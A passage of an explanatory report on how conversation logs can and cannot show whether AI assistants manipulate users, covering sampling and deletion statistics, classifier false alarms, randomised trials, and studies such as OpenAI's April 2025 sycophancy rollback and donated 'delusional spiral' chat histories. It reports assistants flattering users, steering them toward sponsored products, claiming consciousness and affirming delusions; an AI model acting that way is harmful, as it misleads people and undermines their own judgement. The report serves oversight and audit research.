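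Participants could also flag manipulative replies, but 80% never flagged one. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time, yet followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. A provider that relied on user complaints to find manipulation would therefore miss most of it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that the assistant was steering them toward sponsored products. Labelling the products "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect.

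### What the text can and can't show

A conversation can persuade someone without containing anything that a manipulation classifier would label, because making many relevant claims seems to be persuasive in itself. In the 2026 experiments, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The most persuasive conversations may therefore contain no guilt trips or invented deadlines.

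Fact-checking wouldn't necessarily detect this influence either. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use fabricated information made more false claims but weren't significantly more persuasive. An auditor can't use accuracy to estimate how far Ruth's opinion moved, though it matters a great deal to whether her assistant treated her fairly.

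Manipulative wording can also fail to change beliefs. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the median change in belief was close to zero, even though most versions of the assistant used manipulative tactics. Ruth might ignore an appeal to fear, or already hold the belief the assistant is pushing. In both cases, a classifier would correctly label the wording as manipulative, and a provider might have good reason to remove it, but the label wouldn't show that the wording had changed her mind.

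| What an auditor wants to know about Ruth | What her logs can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Flattery, pressure or appeals to fear in the replies | Whether they affected her |
| Claims | How many the assistant made, and which ones were false | Whether she read or believed them |
| One-sidedness | Fewer alternatives and shorter warnings over the year | Why the answers changed |
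| Belief | Opinions she happened to express | What she thought but never typed |
| Later behaviour | A purchase, if she mentioned it | Her bank records |
| Other influences | Her colleague's success with shares | Her brother-in-law, the news and anything else she left out |

The log also shows who changed position first, which matters because people influence models too. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, participants who reasoned step by step changed the model's response 41% of the time. If Ruth began writing more favourably about the managed fund before the assistant stopped mentioning the alternatives, it may have been following her lead. If the assistant stopped mentioning them first, the case against it is stronger, though she could still have made up her mind outside the chat without telling it.

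## Statistical reasoning: what short, sampled and deleted logs hide

To tell whether Ruth or the assistant changed position first, an auditor needs logs from the weeks when it happened. Those logs may have expired, the sample may have missed them, or Ruth may have deleted them. A bigger sample makes up for only some of these gaps. The calculations on windows, sampling, deletion and false alarms are about reading the record, and proving influence is harder even when no logs are missing.

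### Short windows

Suppose a classifier scores each of Ruth's conversations from 0 to 100 for how much she seems to favour investing. Her true view rises in a straight line, and each score misses it by a random error with standard deviation σ. If she has r conversations a day and the provider keeps T days of them, the standard error of her estimated drift per day (the typical size of the mistake) is about

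σ√(12 / (rT³))

This comes from a standard result about fitting straight lines. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, use it in the form σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances between each observation's date and the average date. If Ruth spreads her rT conversations evenly, the squared distance averages T²/12, so the sum is rT³/12.

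Cutting the window from 360 days to 30 leaves a twelfth of the conversations, spread over a twelfth of the time, so the standard error grows by a factor of 12^1.5, or about 42. The table shows the effect on Ruth's thirty conversations if σ is 10 points.

| Logs kept | Conversations | Standard error of her drift, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full year | 30 | 6 |
| Last six months | 15 | 18 |
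| Last 90 days | 7 or 8 | 51 |
| Last 30 days | 2 or 3 | 263 |
| First 30 days and last 30 days | About 5 | 10 |

An auditor with the full year of logs would easily notice a rise of 20 points, but with only the last 30 days, the standard error is more than twice the length of the whole scale. The formula is only rough for two or three conversations, though a better one wouldn't help much. It also assumes that the errors are independent. If Ruth worried about money throughout March, all her March scores would be too low, which would distort estimates from short windows most.

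The last row of the table follows from a finding in *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* (Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick, 2024) that a longer time span usually adds more precision than extra observations. For example, the Berlin Ageing Study measured people six times over 13 years. With five rounds, it would have had the same statistical power if it had run 12 days longer. When change follows a straight line, the best design puts half the observations at the start and half at the end. A provider could therefore keep most of the precision by storing only each user's first and latest months, which make up a sixth of the text.

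That works well only if the change is gradual. If the assistant's answers changed all at once when a terser version arrived in August, comparing the first and last months would show a difference but not when it began. Change-point detection looks for such jumps by splitting a history at each possible date and comparing the averages on either side. Splitting Ruth's year in the middle gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference, so a 10-point jump would be fairly clear. But thirty conversations have 29 possible splits, and trying them all makes a large difference more likely to appear by chance, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold. With a record of release dates, the auditor can avoid this problem by testing only the August release date. A 30-day window taken at a random time of year would include that date only about one time in twelve.

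### What more users can fix

If everyone drifts at the same rate, an auditor can make up for a short window by averaging over more people. Matching the precision of full-year histories takes 12³, or 1,728, times as many 30-day histories. Instead of following 1,000 users for a year, the auditor would need to follow 1.7 million for a month, which is a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If share prices jump that month, a million users may all become keener on investing at the same time.

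Averages also hide drift when people move in opposite directions. Suppose half of users move 20 points a year toward investing and half move 20 points away from it. The average drift is zero, however many users the auditor includes. The 1,728 figure is also too high in this case, because differences between people now limit the precision of both designs. Matching the precision of the full-year average would take only about 158 times as many users, but that average would still hide the drift.

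To find out who drifted, the auditor has to measure each user's drift. The correlation between measured and true drift in this example, calculated with the method Brandmaier and colleagues set out in 2024, is about 0.95 with full-year histories and 0.08 with 30-day ones. An auditor who used 30-day histories to find the users with the steepest drift would be choosing almost at random. With about 240,000 30-day histories and exact knowledge of how noisy the scores were, the auditor could detect that users drifted at different rates, but still couldn't tell which users drifted more.

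A small group of badly affected users is just as easy to miss. If one user in 1,000 drifts 50 points and nobody else moves, the average rises by only 0.05 points.

### Sampling conversations or accounts

Suppose an auditor can read only one conversation in 1,000, chosen independently at random, and a user has 300 conversations in a year. The auditor has a 74% chance of seeing none of that user's conversations, a 22% chance of seeing one, and about a 4% chance of seeing two or more. Detecting any change in the user requires at least two.

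Sampling one account in 1,000, instead of one conversation in 1,000, gives the auditor about the same amount of text to read at about the same cost. For ChatGPT, this would mean 1.2 million complete histories, which Luna could read once for about $39,000. The auditor could make 1,000 times as many comparisons between conversations from the same user, because any two of a user's conversations have a one-in-1,000 chance of both appearing in the account sample, compared with one in a million in the conversation sample.

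| Question | Conversation sampling | Account sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What share of answers about funds omit the fee? | Yes, efficiently | Yes, less efficiently |
| Did answers in general change after a release? | Yes | Yes |
| What share of users ever received a false claim? | No | Yes |
| How many users' answers drifted as Ruth's did? | No | Yes |
| Did it happen to Ruth herself? | Almost never | Only if the sample includes her |

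Account sampling is less efficient for questions about single answers because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, a sample with 300 conversations per account needs about 16 times as many conversations as a sample of independent conversations for the same precision. The auditor also has to allow for this correlation when calculating margins of error, and can do so by resampling whole accounts instead of single conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem, with pairs of reviews of the same scientific paper, by resampling whole papers.

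When music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics wanted a sample of Claude's prompts and answers, a court had to decide how large the sample should be. Both sides accepted an expected rate of 6 relevant records in 100,000. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set the sample at 5 million records, of which about 300 should be relevant, with a margin of error of about 34 either way. The publishers' proposed margin would have required roughly 26 million records, and Anthropic's about 1 million. By the same formula, estimating a rate of one affected user in 1,000 with the same relative margin as the court's sample takes about 300,000 accounts.

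In the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers objected to assuming a single rate for many different kinds of prompt and output. The same objection applies to persuasion. A sample large enough to measure how often an assistant flatters people might contain no examples of the assistant favouring a fund in return for a hidden commission.

### Deletion

A random sample of surviving logs represents only those logs. Anderson Kill notes that the 20 million logs in the Times case exclude deleted and temporary chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein shared Wang's concern that some users delete chats to hide infringement, calling it a "permissible inference". Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a record is missing depends on its contents.

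Suppose 1,000 users out of 100,000 have been manipulated. Half of them come to distrust the assistant and delete their histories, while a tenth of the other users delete theirs.

| Histories | Affected users | Other users | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Kept | 500 | 89,100 | 0.56% |
| Deleted | 500 | 9,900 | 4.8% |

An auditor who reads every surviving history, with no classifier errors, will report 0.56%, little more than half the true rate. Repeating the audit on 100 million users would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. The estimate can also be too high, if satisfied users delete more because they have confided more.

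The auditor can put limits on the true rate if the provider reports how many histories are missing. With 10,400 missing in this example, the true rate must lie between 0.5% (500 in 100,000), if none of those users were affected, and 10.9%, if all of them were. The gap between the limits always equals the share of histories missing. According to Belanger, the news publishers alleged that OpenAI destroyed about a third of user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. If a third of users' histories were missing, the limits would be 33 percentage points apart.

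Assumptions can narrow the range. If the auditor assumes that people who deleted their histories were at most three times as likely to be affected as people who kept them, the upper limit falls from 10.9% to 0.67%. But that range excludes the true rate of 1%, because in the example those who deleted theirs were more than eight times as likely to be affected. If the auditor instead assumed a ratio of at most ten, the upper limit would be 1.08% and the range would include the true rate. The auditor cannot determine from the surviving logs which assumption to use.

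Checking a random sample of the deleted histories before they expire works much better. If the auditor checked 1,000 of the 10,400 deleted histories and found 48 affected, the estimate for all users would be 1%, with limits of about 0.86% and 1.14%. OpenAI's 30-day retention of deleted chats would allow enough time for an automated check, although users who had asked for deletion might still object.

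The sample has to come from the deleted histories alone, not from a mixture like the one in OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025). According to MLex's *News outlets say OpenAI's US data-sampling proposal is too narrow* (2025), the publishers objected that OpenAI's two samples weren't distinct enough.

People who stop using an assistant cause the same problem without deleting anything. In the Berlin Ageing Study, about 83% of participants returned each year, so about 137 of every 200 would remain after two years. Brandmaier and colleagues' formulas for the lost precision assume that people drop out at random. But if Ruth decides in June that the assistant recommends one fund too strongly and switches to another company's assistant, her history ends there. The histories that run to December will then come disproportionately from people who had no such doubts.

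### False alarms

Suppose one user in 1,000 is affected, and a classifier that reads whole histories flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of unaffected users alone (its specificity). Among a million users, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 who are affected and 9,990 of the 999,000 who aren't, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Among 1.2 billion users, it would flag about 13 million, 12 million of them wrongly.

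For half the alarms to be right, specificity would have to reach about 99.91%. Checking each alarm with a second classifier that has the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to 89%, but only if the two classifiers' errors were independent. They may well not be, since two language models can misread the same enthusiastic but honest answer. The 99% specificity also has to apply to whole histories. If the classifier read conversations one at a time with 99% specificity and independent errors, 95% of unaffected users with 300 conversations would get at least one false alarm.

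An auditor who only wants to know how many users are affected doesn't need every alarm to be right. A correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models used as judges, works backwards from the share flagged:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The classifier flags 1.089% of users, nearly eleven times the true rate. Putting the flagged rate into the formula gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or exactly one in 1,000.

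Specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. If specificity were 99.1%, the same 1.089% would imply 2.1 affected users in 1,000. If it were 98.9%, the estimate would fall below zero. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 unaffected histories, and even then the auditor couldn't rule out a true rate of zero.

This happens with real data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the correction relied on only three labelled examples of nonexistent items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

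A classifier that flags nothing isn't reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of agents that handle transactions, and the model recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate, so the auditor needs people to label some cases independently. Those cases should come from the same random sample as the audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient test set can mislead if the classifier does worse on high-risk material.

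Even a correct count of manipulative wording doesn't show how many people changed their minds, so Shen and colleagues want safety work to move from detecting tactics to auditing their effect on beliefs.

### Why a perfect archive doesn't prove cause

Suppose the provider has kept everything and a perfect classifier confirms that Ruth's enthusiasm for investing rose by 20 points as the warnings shrank. At least three explanations fit:

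- The assistant's answers made her keener.
- Rising share prices or her brother-in-law made her keener, and the assistant adapted to her questions.
- She had already decided to invest, so she chose to ask about funds instead of savings accounts, and the answers followed the topic.

All three could produce the same text. *BeliefShift* (2026) similarly distinguishes people who revise a belief because of new evidence from people whose belief shifts because a model keeps nudging them, although the two look alike on the surface. An auditor could compare Ruth with users who never asked about investing, but those users were probably less interested from the start. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that the provider recorded, such as age, but not for unrecorded ones, such as Sunday lunches.

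**Random assignment** separates the effect of the assistant's version from other influences. If a random half of users gets the version that always states fees and risks, influences such as share prices or a brother-in-law's advice will affect both halves about equally, and any difference beyond chance will come from the version.

The provider should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one version of the assistant. If Ruth switched between two versions every week, her views in December would reflect both. Memory summaries produced by one version also shouldn't be passed to the other.

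To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, each group would need about 1,900 people who answered questionnaires, assuming the 22-point spread in belief changes that Shen and colleagues found. In the 2026 experiments, a difference of about 2 points remained months after one conversation. If only one person in 1,000 moved, but by 50 points, each group would need about 3 million people.

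A classifier could do better here, even though most of its alarms are false. If one version affected one user in 1,000 and the other affected nobody, the classifier described above would flag 1.089% of the first group and 1% of the second. About 200,000 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. This works only if the classifier has the same false-alarm rate for both versions, and a change in writing style might alter that rate.

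Even a perfect trial only compares two versions, so if both favour the managed fund equally, it detects no difference. It also measures effects on groups, so it can't show what Ruth would have done with the other version.

**Staggered releases** are the next best option. Suppose a provider releases a new version to some users in June and to the rest in September. Over the summer, enthusiasm for investing rises by 11 points among users with the new version and by 8 points among those still waiting. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the new version would seem to have caused all 11 points, but subtracting the other group's rise leaves 3. This assumes that enthusiasm would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new version. If paying customers get new versions first and also own more shares, that assumption may fail. Randomising the order of release would make the assumption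 much safer.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) tried a weaker version of this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave people access to OpenAI's models. The data covered 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers checked whether the ideas in users' messages became less diverse when the site switched to a new GPT version. They expected other influences to change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on a switch date would point to the model.

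On the researchers' main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could test. But when they followed individual users and controlled for differences between them, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant effect, and the main measure narrowly missed significance. The overall change may therefore partly reflect who was using the site. The researchers also had no comparison group that kept the old version, so they couldn't rule out the effect of something else that happened in the same week.

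All of these comparisons need records of what each user received, and a product name isn't enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. An auditor whose logs showed only that name wouldn't have known that users had received different assistants.

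Chatbots' answers also change in smaller ways from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions repeatedly and found that every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Over 25 days, the scores from Gemini and three Claude settings drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Same-day gaps between most of the different models were 0.67 to 0.88 points. Possible causes include updates, changes in which system handles a question, and new material from web searches. The log therefore needs to include the exact model build, the system prompt and whatever the assistant retrieved from the web.

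It also needs everything else in the model's context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted considerably after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more susceptible to gradual shifts as it read and did research. Two users with the same version can therefore end up with assistants that lean in different directions. In Ruth's case, part of the push toward the managed fund may have come from her own earlier messages, which the assistant received again as memory notes.

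## Studies of real conversations: what logs have shown so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have each run classifiers over millions of their users' conversations and published some of the results. Outside researchers have done similar work on smaller collections of conversations that users published or donated. These studies are strong evidence that a provider can read logs in bulk. They are much weaker evidence about influence, partly because most of them sampled single conversations and did not follow the same person across several.

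### Summaries of single conversations

Anthropic studies ordinary use with Clio, a system that shows staff what people do with Claude without showing them the chats. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. A program turns each answer into an embedding and sorts similar embeddings into groups.
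3. The program discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still reveals something private.
6. A model arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings for staff to browse.

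If Ruth had used Claude, step 1 would have turned her January and October conversations into nearly the same sentence, something like "the user asks how to invest savings". Both would have been grouped with thousands of strangers' conversations, and nothing in the output would have linked the two. Step 3 removes rare patterns. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep. If the assistant had steered only forty people toward the managed fund, in one conversation each, a rule like that would have protected those people from curious staff but also hidden their conversations from an auditor.

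Staff would learn more if they used step 1 of Clio to identify which investments each answer recommended. They could then compare the groups month by month and might see the managed fund recommended more often. But that would show a change in the assistant's answers overall, and staff still could not follow Ruth's own conversations through the year.

Clio can find some patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. Those accounts were detectable because they all did the same thing, whereas Ruth's drift consists of small differences between her conversations.

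Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. It identified their broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Recognising a topic is much easier than noticing that a warning has become shorter, so an auditor of persuasion shouldn't expect the same accuracy. Running Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups, but Tamkin and colleagues concede that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to free text.

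### How often Claude might mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and two outside academics, is probably the closest any provider has come to auditing persuasion. It used Clio to look for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. This overlaps with manipulation but doesn't require a hidden aim.

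One study examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion or making up information counted as severe distortion of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

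The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had done something that conflicted with their values, often sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because the user had to reveal the harm in the same conversation. Ruth would have had to return to her December chat and write that she wished she'd never bought the fund. Most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to complain.

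Anthropic compared the model's grades with human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human's. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a model that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The first filter also dropped just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

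A bigger problem for an auditor is that a rate per conversation reveals very little about how many people are affected. Suppose each user has 300 conversations a year. If severe distortion occurs in conversations at random, about 20% of users will have at least one such conversation in a year. If it instead occurs in every conversation of a few users and in no others, only 0.076% will. The published rate is consistent with both cases. Sharma and colleagues say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, a limit they call consequential.

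Ruth's conversations would probably have passed their grading too. She asked for advice and made her own decisions, which counts as mild at worst on their scale. "Biased information" is rated as moderate distortion, but no single answer to Ruth looked clearly biased.

Because of retention limits, ordinary Claude chats didn't go back far enough to show whether the problem was growing, so the researchers used more than 500,000 chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Anthropic's help page sets no fixed period for ordinary chats, so perhaps the copies available to researchers expire before the ones users can see. In the rated chats, moderate and severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

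This could mean that Claude got worse, and the timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people rate a chat to complain about one, so personal conversations make up a larger share of rated chats. A year of ordinary logs would have removed the doubt about who gives ratings.

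OpenAI's large study of ordinary use, by Chatterji and colleagues, also worked mostly by labelling single messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the study's size as 1.5 million conversations and lists practical guidance among the everyday uses. Ruth's questions would get that label whether the guidance was good or bad.

### Studies that followed people

OpenAI has followed individual users as well, at least twice. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied people who might be growing emotionally attached to the assistant. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They added anyone who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on any day and kept them in the study from then on. They compared these people with randomly chosen voice users,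 across more than 3 million conversations in all, and followed about 6,000 of the heavy users for three months.

Classifiers labeled each conversation's transcript for features such as whether the assistant had used a pet name. The system stored the labels with the user's internal identifier and kept no text for the study. For each user, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with a given label. OpenAI has therefore already run a small version of the design described earlier, in which a provider scores each conversation once and compares the scores over time. The same method would have charted Ruth's year if the classifiers had counted the funds mentioned in each conversation instead of checking for pet names.

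Most heavy users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, most users' rates stayed flat or fell slightly, while a small group's rose.

Neither trend is easy to interpret. The researchers fitted lines only for users active on at least 14 days, roughly half the group. With so few days, some lines will slope upward by chance. The downward slopes may partly reflect how people entered the study, since someone who joins on one of their most intense days is likely to have less intense days afterwards. Phang and colleagues say they didn't know enough about the users to tell whether the model or events in their lives had caused the increases.

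The researchers also had survey answers from about 400 people with enough English conversations to classify. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often, so the labels reflected something that people also reported about themselves.

The same project shows how logs can mislead. In ordinary use, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But in the four-week trial described earlier, which randomly assigned 981 people to voice or text, the assistant showed more emotional behaviour in the typed version than in either voice version. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. An auditor with only the logs might have concluded that voice was causing people to engage more emotionally.

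*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The study led to the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions, but OpenAI did not act on it for months.

OpenAI's 2026 study of new accounts was much closer to account sampling. It sampled 0.1% of users who opened accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 (100,000 for every 100 million) and tracked them to the end of May. A classifier sorted their messages into 53 kinds of use. After six months, people had tried twice as many kinds as in their first 28 days.

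That follow-up is long enough to show some gradual changes, but it covers seven and a half months at most, and only people who joined by the end of November can count toward the six-month figures. OpenAI left out banned users, under-18s and anyone who sent nothing in their first 28 days. The study measured what people did with ChatGPT and did not examine persuasion. It did, however, do the hard part of the record-keeping by drawing a random sample of accounts, using a classifier, and comparing each person with their own first month.

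### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. This is the best-documented case of a provider accidentally changing how its assistant influences people. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

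OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Automated tests look good, and users in a small trial like the new version. Some expert testers say it "felt" slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
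| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI ran an A/B test before launch, assigning users to versions at random, but it measured the wrong things. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the new version won because users came back more often, and that management overruled the team responsible for the model's tone. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. The company had also begun training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

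OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that complaints were also spreading in public, from users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI's monitoring may have included running classifiers on new conversations, but its account doesn't mention re-scanning stored ones.

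Detecting a rise in flattery wouldn't have taken many answers. If the share of answers with excessive flattery had risen from 10% to 15%, for example, running a classifier on about 700 answers from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Flattery appears in single answers, so a sample of conversations would have been enough, and OpenAI had the conversations. But its launch process had no classifier for flattery and no rule that a bad result would stop the launch.

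OpenAI caught the sudden change over one weekend, but a milder form of the same behaviour had already been in use for weeks. In March, Sam Altman and other executives were getting strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from March and also had problems with flattery, as The Decoder notes. The Times investigation also reported that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening", as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

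In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". To do so, it would have had to follow the same users over time. OpenAI had also seen cases where a user's stored memory made the flattery worse.

### Public and donated conversations

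Outsiders can read real transcripts in two main public collections. WildChat contains about a million conversations, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues published in 2024 with the users' permission. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million, mostly from people comparing models on a public test site in 2023.

Neither WildChat nor LMSYS is much use for following someone like Ruth. WildChat identifies users mainly by internet address, and its million conversations come from about 200,000 addresses, an average of five each. It counts a person who changes networks as two users and may count a family sharing a connection as one. People also behave differently on a site that publishes their chats, and few would discuss their life savings there. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test the models' limits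 in LMSYS.

Donated histories are much richer, but there are few of them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on histories from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a conscious version of a character. Another tried to found a church. A third came to believe that OpenAI was killing conscious AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

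The researchers drew up 28 labels and used a Gemini model to apply them. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious in 21.2% of its messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romantic interest may not have caused the extra length, because people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely both to express it and to stay.

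Although whole histories were available, the model assessed each message with only the three before it as context. People identified the slow changes in the participants' stories by reading the logs.

The labels also needed a lot of checking. On a test set, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Two researchers reread all 133 messages the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. The paper's figures sometimes conflict. It gives both 33.3% and 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violence when users expressed violent thoughts. The lower figure may be a slip, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

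The study can't show how common such harm is, because every participant reported it. It also has no comparison group. Most of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed these users, but chatbots may do much the same with people who come to no harm. Moore and colleagues say their labels describe what happened to the participants and shouldn't be used to test whether a conversation is delusional. They couldn't establish which model nine of the 19 participants had used, information that a provider's own logs would have included.

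These 19 histories are better evidence about harm, though, than Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations, because journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events that the logs described, and many participants gave interviews. An auditor of Ruth's year would also need evidence from outside the logs, starting with her bank statements.

### Test accounts and simulated users

Auditors who can't get real histories can create artificial ones. The simplest way is to open test accounts and send each the same messages. A more elaborate way is to have a second model play the user and a third judge the answers. Moore and colleagues cite several such tools, including some that test whether a chatbot encourages delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's former partners at MIT used simulated conversations about mental health crises and found that a newer ChatGPT model did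 much better than before, but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

Test accounts can show more clearly than any collection of real logs what makes an assistant change its answers. Suppose an auditor opens 1,000 accounts, asks Ruth's questions from all of them, and has a random half also mention a colleague who made money from shares. If the assistant mentions the managed fund more often in that half, the remark caused the difference.

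But a simulated Ruth has no savings or opinions, so she can't be persuaded of anything. The auditor also has to decide in advance what she will ask, and could easily miss the sequence that matters. If a program runs all thirty conversations in an afternoon, they all go to one model version, so the test misses any change made in August. Running them in real time takes a year. A test through the API may also leave out the memory and system prompt that shaped Ruth's answers in the app.

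### What browsing panels showed about YouTube

Researchers faced a similar problem with YouTube around 2018, when many people believed its recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. YouTube's chief product officer said that year that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. That figure could not confirm or refute the belief, because it didn't show who was watching extreme videos or how they had found them.

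Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) studied desktop browsing records from 2016 to 2019 for about 310,000 Americans who had agreed to be tracked by the research company Nielsen. They found no evidence that YouTube's recommendations were systematically leading people to far-right videos. Viewers of such videos tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web, which YouTube's own logs couldn't have shown.

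Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recruited a much smaller group of 1,181 people, who answered questionnaires and installed a browser extension that recorded which videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended to them. A small group with high racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and many of them subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who didn't subscribe. Because the researchers had asked about resentment separately, they could infer that the attitudes probably came before the viewing.

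These studies answer much of the question, but not all of it. Both recorded browsing on computers and missed the phone app. The 2023 study collected its data in 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations, so its data don't show how the earlier system behaved. Neither study could rule out that recommendations had changed a few people.

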